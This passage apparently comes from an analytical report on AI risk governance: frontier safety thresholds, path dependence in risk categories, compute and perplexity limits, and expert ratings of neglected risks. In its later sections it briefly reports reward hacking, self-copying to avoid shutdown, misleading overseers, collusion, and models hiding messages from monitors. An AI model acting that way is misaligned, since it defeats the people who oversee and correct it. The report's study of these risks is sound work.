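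Concentration of power, where AI lets a few people or organisations gain far more control over everyone else, is not listed even as an example. The EU Code mentions power-seeking under loss of control, but there the term refers to a model's behaviour. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* names power concentration as one of the risks that automated AI research could worsen, which may be why some companies would not list it separately. But a government could use existing models to control its citizens without crossing a threshold for research speed.

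Policies have changed since METR's count. Anthropic's version 2.2 listed cyber operations as needing more investigation and set no threshold for them, but METR's table counts them among the threat models that version covers. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. That lowers the cyberattack total from ten to nine. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber abilities, but version 3.0 does not commit it to adding safeguards when a model reaches a particular level. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, used OpenAI's framework from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025, so those two companies' entries in METR's table had not changed by then.

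### The same danger with different thresholds

Companies that list the same danger may still act on it at very different points. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compared Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that their thresholds differ in what they cover, what type of thing they measure and whether outsiders can check them.

The paper found that Anthropic has no cyber threshold and that OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", has no equivalent at the other two companies. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

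The difference in type is less obvious. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add. The paper calculates the harm expected from one kind of attack in a year as

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempted attacks, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the average harm from a success. With 1,000 attempts, a 2% success rate and $5 million of damage each time, the expected harm is $100 million. Now suppose a new model can attack a well-defended company from start to finish. This probably meets OpenAI's description of "High", whatever happens next. If the model raises the criminals' success rate to 6%, it adds $200 million of expected harm, but if they already had good tools and the rate only reaches 2.2%, it adds $10 million. Google DeepMind might count the first case as severe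 and the second as tolerable.

The answer also depends on the baseline a company compares its model with. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline from 2023 for its initial assessments. Meta asks whether a model makes possible something that existing tools, including other companies' models, do not. The Frontier Model Forum warns that moving baselines can lead to "risk creep". If each new model is allowed to add 5% to the current level of risk, ten models could raise it by 63% (1.05^10 is about 1.63).

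Outsiders often cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold because companies rely on private tests. This can be true even when the threshold is a precise number. For example, xAI says it will release a model only if the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but the questions come from an internal benchmark.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes common minimum thresholds instead. A model would reach the lowest cyberattack threshold by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network even once within a fixed computing budget. No model from before 2026 had done this. In tests of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. The researchers also found a measure of research speed that fits all three companies' wording on automated AI research.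 A common threshold is hardest to justify for biological weapons, the danger that companies most widely agree to list, because the researchers judged the evidence too thin to support a number.

### Expert consensus or a common source

The Frontier Model Forum explains the similar lists by saying that "consensus is emerging" on three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour. It suggests that a risk belongs in a framework if the AI model makes it worse than existing tools do, the harm would be severe and widespread, there is a credible route to that harm, and the harm could be sudden or irreversible.

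These criteria are sensible, and several companies could apply them separately and get similar results. Biological weapons clearly meet them. Governments worried about such weapons long before language models existed, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and RAND have each assessed whether AI makes them easier to produce. A company that tests its own model and then keeps biological weapons on its list adds some evidence of its own.

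The criteria are less useful for explaining how the lists arose. The Forum published them in June 2025, when all six of its members already had frameworks, so the criteria may describe earlier choices better than they explain them. The Forum also represents the companies whose agreement it reports. It says each member's framework covers at least two of the three areas. That is a fairly low threshold, but according to METR's list, all six members named both weapons and cyberattacks in 2025.

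The people who formed this consensus were also in contact with one another. The Forum describes developers and outside experts exchanging information about extreme risks. This may well have improved everyone's judgement, but it also means that their opinions are not independent.

The other explanation is that a few authors and evaluators spread one template. METR designed the original scheme, advised on the first policy, compared the later ones and now offers example drafts. Anthropic's acknowledgement proves the first link. The unusual exit clauses and matching phrases suggest others. This explains the structure of the frameworks well.

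Copying from METR's 2023 proposal explains the companies' method better than their list of dangers. If they had simply copied the proposal, its two worked examples, biological weapons and autonomous replication, should both be common. Biological weapons appear in 11 of the 12 policies, but only Magic lists autonomous replication as a threat model, and OpenAI lists it as a research category. Ten policies list cyberattack, which was not one of METR's main examples, though METR did mention that self-copying systems could commit cybercrime. Companies apparently adopted METR's method but chose the dangers more freely or took them from other sources.

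Similar lists from China offer a partial check, because Chinese organisations answer to a different government and none of METR's 12 companies is Chinese. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The laboratory's accompanying tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception and self-replication. Neither American commercial pressure nor California's law, which did not yet exist, easily explains this overlap. But the overlap is not independent confirmation, because Anthropic's policy had been public for almost two years and the Chinese framework could have drawn on it. The laboratory also tested for collusion between AI systems, a multi-agent risk that none of the 12 companies lists as a threat model.

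## Why early categories and thresholds persist

A category or threshold can stay in use long after the reasons for choosing it have weakened. One explanation is path dependence, in which early choices make later changes difficult. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that its designers arranged the keys partly to stop early typewriters' type bars from jamming. Typists learned the layout, offices bought machines their typists could use, and new typists learned whatever layout the offices had. As a result, the layout stayed in use after typewriters stopped jamming.

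Learning that the first choice was wrong can end an information cascade, but path dependence can continue because anyone who switches alone has to spend time or money doing so and no longer matches everyone else.

### What keeps an early choice in place

W. Brian Arthur, an economist who studied competing technologies in the 1980s, identified four reasons why an option can become more attractive as more people adopt it: set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. All four can apply to risk frameworks, for example when a company that tests its models for help with biological weapons considers spending the money on tests for collusion between AI agents instead.

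The company has already paid to set up its biology tests. It recruited novices, wrote tasks and hired specialists to mark the answers, and it can reuse most of this work on its next model. It would have to build a collusion test from scratch. Its staff have also learned from earlier rounds of biology testing, for instance which tasks a model can pass by luck. Other companies test for biological weapons too, so outsiders can compare the results, which they couldn't do with a collusion score. Finally, the company expects regulators to keep asking about biological weapons, which the EU's Code of Practice names, so money spent on those tests seems unlikely to be wasted.

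None of these reasons depends on which danger is worse.

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that path dependence is often stronger in politics than in markets. A firm with a bad product loses customers, but political goals are often vague and results are hard to trace to a particular rule, so people are slower to notice mistakes. Politicians also tend to think in the short term, and they sometimes deliberately make rules hard to change. His argument seems especially relevant to rare disasters. A slow keyboard slows a typist down a little every day, but a list that omits a serious risk may cause no visible trouble until the harm occurs.

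### Two categories in an urn

The Pólya urn, a model from probability theory that Arthur and Pierson both used, shows how an early lead can last. The urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B, representing two competing categories. Whoever writes a new document draws a ball at random, adopts its category, and returns the ball along with another of the same kind. Each use of a category therefore makes later writers more likely to choose it.

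The chance that the first three documents all adopt A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The chance for B is the same, so the first three documents agree by luck half the time. When they agree, the urn then contains four balls of the category they adopted and one of the other, so the next document has an 80% chance of adopting that category too. The category's expected share of the urn stays at 80% however many documents follow. After one more draw, for example, it is 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 4/6 = 0.8. The actual share varies from one run to another, but the category ends up with a majority in 15 runs out of 16.

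Early adoptions change A's share much more than later ones. If the urn already held 50 balls of each kind, three documents in a row adopting A would raise its share only from 50% to 51.5%.

Neither category is better than the other in this model, so even a large majority for A is no evidence of its quality.

The model ignores differences in quality between categories and doesn't allow a document to include both A and B. A law probably influences later writers more than a blog post does, but in the model each adds one ball. Writers can't invent a category C or withdraw an old document. They can also switch categories freely, so the urn describes imitation but not the switching costs that Arthur and Pierson discussed. In some of Arthur's models, writers choose the leading category with a probability greater than its share, and one category eventually takes over completely.

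### Training compute in law

Several laws apply to AI models based on their training compute, which is the number of operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, used to train them.

| Text | Threshold in operations | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 | Developers report to the federal government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" |
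| California's Senate Bill 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10^26, plus a training cost above $100 million | Safety duties |
| California's Senate Bill 53, 2025 | 10^26 | The model counts as a "frontier model" |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | 10^26 | Duties similar to California's |

The wording shows that the American threshold spread by copying. The executive order and both California bills refer to "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The threshold outlasted the order that introduced it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California enacted Senate Bill 53 eight months later.

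California legislators also kept the threshold of 10^26 operations when they replaced Senate Bill 1047 with Senate Bill 53, though they dropped much of the earlier bill. The State Assembly's analysis describes Senate Bill 53 as much narrower than its predecessor and reliant mainly on transparency. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, Senate Bill 1047 would have placed duties on computing providers and auditors, while Senate Bill 53 applies only to developers.

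Measuring compute is useful partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. An article on compute thresholds published by the law firm Cravath argues that regulators need clear criteria, because a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty. It also says they should choose the metric carefully.

In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He added that an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had already fallen outside the rules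 for this reason.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's compute figures include the training that follows a model's initial training. Senate Bill 53 counts that training too, so the two totals cover much the same thing. A reply to the post notes that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. If one does, Anthropic remains subject to the law, but the framework it must publish only has to cover models above the threshold, so it could leave out most of its 2026 models.

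Anthropic called the training compute threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported Senate Bill 53, ifeng.com reports. Since June 2026, it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes the company trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to burden competitors.

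However, lowering the threshold still leaves compute as the metric. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 10^26/27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in 2026, which is also below the European threshold. At that rate, lowering a threshold tenfold offsets only about two years of progress. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, which would address the problem more directly.

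Compute thresholds are the clearest example of persistence in AI law so far, though this doesn't show that lawmakers can't revise them. Senate Bill 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, and the European Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation. Lawmakers evidently expected the thresholds to become outdated. Whether they use these powers will be a better test of path dependence than the past three years, when they had little public information about how much compute the best models needed.

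### Where the MIT categories came from

Slattery and colleagues adapted the AI Risk Repository's seven domains from *Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models* (2022), in which Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, sorted 21 risks into six areas. Other studies now use the seven domains to measure what AI documents leave out.

| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | AI Risk Repository |
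|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Discrimination and toxicity |
| Information hazards | Privacy and security |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation |
| Malicious uses | Malicious actors and misuse |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental harm |
| No equivalent area | AI system safety, failures and limitations |

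Six of the seven domains match the older areas, in the same order. But borrowing those areas did not stop the team from adding risks that the older list lacked. The new seventh domain includes loss of control, multi-agent risk and AI welfare (the possibility that AI systems themselves can be harmed), for which there was little room in a taxonomy written for language models.

The team could place 1,506 of its 1,725 risks, or 87%, in the inherited domains, and most of the rest were too vague to classify or were not really risks. A second taxonomy, adapted from a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it. This distinction worked less well, and about 21% of the classified risks went into an "other" category because the cause was unclear or lay in the interaction between people and AI.

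Later studies, including the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues and the review of federal documents by Hung and colleagues, reused the 24 subdomains. These two studies and the original share several authors, so the reuse doesn't show that independent researchers accepted the categories. Coordination still helped, because Hung and colleagues could not have compared what experts feared with what the government wrote if the two datasets had used different categories.

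The drawback of reusing categories is that each study keeps the same boundaries. One subdomain combines cyberattacks, weapons development and mass harm, so malware and nerve gas get a single rating, although frontier safety frameworks usually treat them separately. Another covers dangerous capabilities, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps make a biological weapon could plausibly belong in either. With different boundaries, the same experts could rank the risks differently.

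### A severity scale with no place for AI systems

The Delphi study also borrowed the scale experts used to rate the severity of each harm. It runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with level 5 covering harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues based it on a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, and on work by the researcher Simon Mylius.

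The scale covers ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and civil rights, but none of them covers harm to AI systems. The list of risks included AI welfare, so the researchers told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adapt it to AI systems where appropriate.

Experts found AI welfare difficult to rate, and several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a considered view of how important the risk was. The researchers left AI welfare out of their main chart of severity ratings, although they had collected the data. Hung and colleagues later repeated part of their own analysis without that category.

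A risk can therefore be on the list and still drop out of the results because another borrowed tool has no place for it. This can happen to AI welfare without anyone deciding it was unimportant. The researchers explain this and say that they used the best scale they could find. A new survey could add an eleventh area, but someone would first have to say what harm to AI systems would be as bad as a million human deaths, and there is no accepted way to do that.

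### Perplexity as a common yardstick

AI companies are debating a new metric before laws and tests depend on it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The text is divided into *N* tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model gave a probability of *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then

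log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a log-perplexity of 0.69 (using natural logarithms) and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's chief executive and president backed the idea a week later. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke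 the rules.

A limit on perplexity would avoid the main weakness of compute thresholds, because a model that learns more from the same amount of compute reaches a lower perplexity. Scores for 13 OpenAI models suggest that this matters. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the models' log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year.

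In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), called the measure an excellent research tool and published his own company's scores, but objected to basing a limit on it. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model learns from rewards. Perplexity is measured before that stage.

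*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same perplexity before reinforcement learning but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would probably have allowed most of what OpenAI released in that time.

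Comparing companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. One company divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and gets a loss per token of 900/1,250 = 0.72, while the other uses 1,500 tokens and gets 0.60. If the limit were 0.70, only the second company would have crossed it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit.

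Dividing by the number of characters would solve that problem, but companies would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI used its own code, which it can hardly give to competitors.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers different measures: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These relate more closely to the loss of human oversight that both companies say they want to prevent, but they depend on judgements that a company could make in its own favour. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check them.

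Changing course is still easy because no law refers to perplexity and no auditor has built a test around it, but that could change quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has linked the proposal to the standards that companies promised under the White House accord, the first of which are due in January 2027. If those standards included perplexity, companies would start to collect scores and train staff to interpret them, and regulators would come to expect them. A limit based on perplexity would also not address multi-agent risk, one of the neglected risks, because a perplexity score describes one model and is the same whether a company runs a single copy or a thousand copies that interact.

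### When persistence does no harm

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that QWERTY was a mistake, arguing in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard was poor. August Dvorak, who held the patent, was probably involved in the US Navy study that produced the most favourable figures. A better-controlled government study in 1956 found that retraining typists on his keyboard was not worth the cost. QWERTY may have lasted because it was about as good as the alternative.

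Liebowitz and Margolis later pointed out that people use "path dependence" for different situations. An early choice may persist and be no worse than the alternatives. It may turn out to be worse, but only in light of facts nobody knew at the time. Or people may know of a better option that would be worth switching to, and still not switch. They thought this last situation was rare in markets, because anyone who owns a better product can profit by persuading people to change.

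The MIT categories may well be harmless, since nobody has shown that another set would work better. A threshold of 10^26 was defensible in 2023 but became harder to defend once Anthropic published its figures. If lawmakers kept it as their only test for years after that, it could well be an avoidable mistake. The argument about profit is less reassuring here than for keyboards, because nobody owns a risk category or earns money when others adopt a better one.

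Stable categories also have practical advantages. If a survey repeats the same questions in 2028, researchers can see whether experts have become more worried, but if the categories have changed, they may not be able to tell a change of opinion from a change of definition. Slattery and colleagues argue that inconsistent terms already make it harder to coordinate work on AI risks. Stable thresholds also make it harder for a company to evade a threshold by redefining it whenever its models approach it.

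Researchers can change categories without losing these advantages if they classify their material under both the old and new systems for a while. This now takes little work for documents. The project that supplied Hung and colleagues' data tested several language models and human reviewers on six documents, then had one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classify more than a thousand. Repeating the classification with different categories would mostly take computing time, but new expert ratings would require another survey.

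## Which risks the shared lists leave out

Few AI documents from researchers, companies or the US government mention the risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another. Researchers often list concentration of power, but federal documents rarely mention it, and none of the 12 company policies that METR compared lists it as a threat model. A rarely mentioned risk is not necessarily neglected, so we also need some estimate of how serious each risk is.

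### Lists written by researchers

The AI Risk Repository sorts risks into 24 types. Slattery and colleagues found that the documents in it cover about eight types on average, with a range from one to 20. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the documents, and weapons and cyberattacks in 60%, while multi-agent risks appear in 7% and AI welfare in 3%. If coverage were even, each type would appear in about a third of the documents.

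The two lowest percentages represent very few documents. The team could classify risks from 72 of its 74 documents, and only five of those list multi-agent risks. Those five make up 16% of the 31 documents from 2024 and 2025, and none of the 41 earlier documents lists such risks. AI welfare appears in two documents, one from 2016 and one from 2025.

The five documents that cover multi-agent risks tend to do so in detail. Their entries on these risks make up about 3% of the database, or very roughly ten per document, though one of the five covers nothing else and probably accounts for many of them. By contrast, competitive dynamics, in which companies or countries race each other and release unsafe AI systems as a result, appears in 21% of the documents but makes up only about 1% of the entries, or about one for each document that covers it.

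Most of these lists come from research and have no official standing. Of the 74 documents, 59 are journal articles, preprints or conference papers, and 15 are reports. The team also excluded documents that only cite or discuss someone else's taxonomy, so a hospital that adopted an existing list unchanged would not be in the sample. This makes sense for a project that collects original descriptions of risks, but it removes the plainest copies, so the repository can't be used to measure how common copying is.

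The repository also can't reveal a risk that everyone has missed, because Slattery and colleagues fitted its categories to the risks in the documents. They assigned each entry to only its most relevant type, so they could have put a warning that several AI systems might conspire against their users under misalignment, in which case it would not count as a multi-agent risk.

### What US federal documents mention

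Hung and colleagues applied the same 24 types to 684 US federal documents about AI whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The most widely mentioned risk is that attackers exploit weaknesses in AI systems themselves. It appears in 332 of the 684 documents, a breadth of 49%. Of those documents, 73 also describe clear measures against it, a depth of 22%.

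The risks most closely connected with catastrophe and AI agents get much less attention. Dangerous capabilities appear in 123 documents. These are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. AI that pursues its own goals appears in 38 documents, concentration of power in 21, multi-agent risks in nine and AI welfare in none.

Only one of the 21 documents on concentration of power describes clear measures, and only one of the nine on multi-agent risks does. Depth is not very informative with so few documents. If a second document on multi-agent risks had described clear measures, depth for that risk would have doubled from 11% to 22%.

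The counts include proposals as well as law, so a bill that never passed has the same weight as a major executive order. A document must also discuss the risk itself, so one that creates an oversight office does not count as covering governance failure unless it explains how oversight might fail. Similarly, a programme that gave universities cheap access to computing power might reduce the concentration of power without adding to the 21.

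The figure for weapons and cyberattacks is uncertain because the paper's appendix prints that category's description under the label for fraud, and vice versa. The figure is 112 documents if the labels are correct and 160 if the descriptions are.

### How experts rated the same risks

For the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and surveyed them three times between September and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 109 for multi-agent risks.

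For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and then assuming that companies and governments would take practical and cost-effective measures.

The catastrophic level included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. These outcomes are hard to treat as equally severe. Taken literally, the lower limits equate each death with $100,000 in losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

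Under business as usual, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The other four risks with the highest average severity were weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), concentration of power (18.0%), competitive dynamics (16.6%) and false information (12.8%). The order of the first four means little because the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for concentration of power, for instance, runs from 12.1% to 24.8%.

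AI that pursues its own goals is not among those five, although its chance of causing a catastrophe was about 17%, higher than that of false information. This is because average severity takes account of all five levels of harm. Suppose one risk is equally likely to cause substantial harm (level 3) or severe harm (level 4), so its average severity is 3.5. Another has a 40% chance of catastrophe (level 5) and a 60% chance of minor harm (level 2), so its average is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2. The first risk ranks higher even though it can't cause a catastrophe. Readers who care mainly about catastrophic risk should therefore look at the probabilities before the severity ranking.

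The experts thought practical measures would reduce the risks but leave a good deal of risk. With those measures, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, 11% for concentration of power, 9% for AI pursuing its own goals and 7% for competitive dynamics. All 24 risks, including multi-agent risks, stayed at 5% or more. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary of the study, says that most established risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

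### How far to trust the ratings

Adding these probabilities together would be a mistake because the risks overlap heavily. If a company rushed out a model and terrorists used it to start a pandemic, that single disaster could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, only if those 18 risks were independent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts about the combined chance, and they warn against inferring it.

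They also caution that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated forecasts. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no record of accurate prediction. Some nominated themselves, which may have attracted people who were already worried. The experts also rated their own specialities, which may worry them even more. About 79% came from Europe or North America. Their answers predate every AI model released in 2026.

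Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower numbers, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they used much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the Delphi study. A pandemic that killed ten million people would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not under the 800 million definition. A cyberattack that killed nobody and cost $150 billion would not meet that definition either.

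The definitions probably don't explain the whole difference. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the most accurate forecasters do. They consider their own results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose standard, since it treats 2% and 20% as consistent.

The ratings are more useful for comparing risks than for estimating how likely any one risk is. If the panel was too pessimistic about everything, the ranking could still be roughly right. But a different group of specialists rated each risk, so the ranking could be wrong if some groups exaggerated more than others.

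### Attention beside severity

The table combines the three sources. The federal column gives the number of documents that mention a risk, followed by the number that describe clear measures against it.

| Risk | Repository documents | Federal documents, out of 684 | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 123 (40) | 3.49 | 21.5% |
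| Weapons and cyberattacks | 60% | 112 (48) or 160 (62) | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 21 (1) | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 38 (10) | Outside the top five | About 17% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 251 (41) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| False information | 37% | 91 (25) | 3.44 | 12.8% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 9 (1) | Outside the top five | 5% or more |
| AI welfare | 3% | 0 (0) | No reliable rating | No reliable rating |

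Dangerous capabilities have the highest chance of catastrophe but appear in only about a quarter of the repository's documents. That share may be low partly because these capabilities overlap with weapons and cyberattacks, which the documents cover more often than any other risk in the table.

Concentration of power shows the sharpest contrast between expert concern and official attention. Two in five of the repository's documents list it, compared with 3% of federal documents. Experts in other subjects share the concern. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most from the full list, 23.5% included concentration of power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

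Similarly, the risk of AI pursuing its own goals appears in about half of the repository's documents but only 6% of the federal ones.

Competitive dynamics are the exception, covered by 37% of federal documents and 21% of research lists. Only 41 of the 251 documents describe clear measures, so it would be worth checking how many treat the race as a danger and how many as something to win. Both collections give false information moderate coverage, and it has the lowest catastrophe figure of the five top-rated risks.

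Multi-agent risks get very little attention in either collection, but the experts also considered them less severe on average than the five top-rated risks. They are therefore less clearly neglected than concentration of power. AI welfare can't be soundly compared with the other risks because the severity scale didn't cover harm to AI systems.

### Why the columns can't be subtracted

A neglect score calculated by subtracting attention from severity would depend almost entirely on which column of the table represents severity. Competitive dynamics have an average severity of 3.49, which becomes 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting the federal share of 0.37 gives 0.25, so the risk seems to get too little attention. It seems to get too much if the chance of catastrophe is used instead, because 0.17 − 0.37 = −0.20.

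The share of documents that mention a risk also depends on what else is in the collection. If members of Congress introduced 684 bills about farm drones, and none mentioned multi-agent risks, the share for multi-agent risks would fall by half even though nobody had become less concerned about them.

A safer method is to compare two risks with similar ratings in the same collection. Concentration of power and competitive dynamics have almost the same ratings for severity and the chance of catastrophe, yet competitive dynamics comes up 12 times as often in federal documents. This is fairly good evidence that concentration of power gets less attention than a comparable risk.

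### What the thinly covered risks are

Concentration of power is a risk because the most capable AI systems take a lot of money, data and computing power to build, so a few companies or governments may end up owning them. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument for why this concentration could last. Governments and employers currently depend on people's work and consent, and people can respond to abuse by striking, shopping elsewhere or voting. If AI did most of the work, those responses would be much less effective.

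A government that wants to monitor its critics has traditionally needed many officials to read letters and listen to calls, and some of them may refuse or leak the plan. With AI, it could do the same job with a handful of people. Slattery and colleagues warn that such a system could be very hard to dismantle once a state relies on it.

Making models safer would not necessarily help, because the AI in this example does what its owner wants. MIT suggests that such problems may need competition policy and labour protections alongside technical safeguards. One expert in the Delphi study called concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", since the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to benefit from it.

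An AI can come to pursue its own goals because of an ordinary mistake in training. Suppose a company rewards a customer service system for every complaint it closes. The system may learn to mark complaints as closed without solving them, a failure researchers call reward hacking. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but Slattery and colleagues describe how a far more capable one might recognise when nobody is checking, mislead people about its aims, persuade them to give it money or computing power, and copy itself elsewhere to avoid being shut down.

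Multi-agent risks can arise even if each system works well by itself. Slattery and colleagues divide them into three forms:

- Miscoordination: the systems share a goal but get in each other's way. In one experiment, some driving models had learned American customs for letting emergency vehicles through and others had learned Indian ones. All of them were trying to clear a path, but they blocked traffic in 77.5% of the scenarios.
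- Conflict: the systems have different goals and compete in harmful ways, for example by escalating a military crisis.
- Collusion: the systems cooperate when they shouldn't. Pricing systems at rival shops might learn that both earn more by keeping prices high. Researchers have also shown that advanced language models can hide messages to each other in ordinary text without an equally capable monitoring model noticing.

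These problems are difficult to find by testing one model at a time, as companies mostly do under their frameworks. A driving model that passed every test in American traffic could still fail when it met a model trained on Indian driving customs. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and 200 form 19,900. An expert quoted in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* said that "no one would know what was going on" if 100 or 200 linked agents were running across the United States, Europe and Asia.

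AI welfare matters only if some AI systems can have experiences such as pain, and nobody knows how to establish whether any can. Slattery and colleagues think the subject deserves attention until researchers can confidently rule out such experiences.

Neither collection gives a total for agentic risk, because none of the 24 types is specifically "risks from AI agents". A warning about an agent that deletes a company's files might count as a lack of reliability, and one about an agent that resists shutdown as AI pursuing its own goals. Another type, loss of human agency, covers people handing important decisions to AI and appears in 34% of the repository's documents and in 64 federal ones. Slattery and colleagues observe that most existing lists concentrate on language models and cover agents less, but they don't give a figure.

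### Which documents cover which risks

Catastrophic risks as a whole are not missing from AI documents. Different kinds of document cover different ones.

General ethics principles concentrate on privacy, fairness and transparency, and probably give existential risk little space. Frontier safety frameworks have nearly the reverse pattern. Most cover weapons and cyberattacks, but only a third of the 12 that METR reviewed list misalignment or loss of control, and none lists multi-agent risks.

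Research lists cover the widest range of risks. Weapons, misalignment and concentration of power each appear in at least 40% of the repository's documents, so they are hardly neglected there. Federal documents mostly cover the security and reliability of AI systems, with much less on misalignment or concentration of power.

So a company or agency that wanted to add concentration of power to its framework could start from many existing descriptions, but for multi-agent risks it would have only a handful of lists to draw on, all of them recent.

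### Whether existing law fills the gaps

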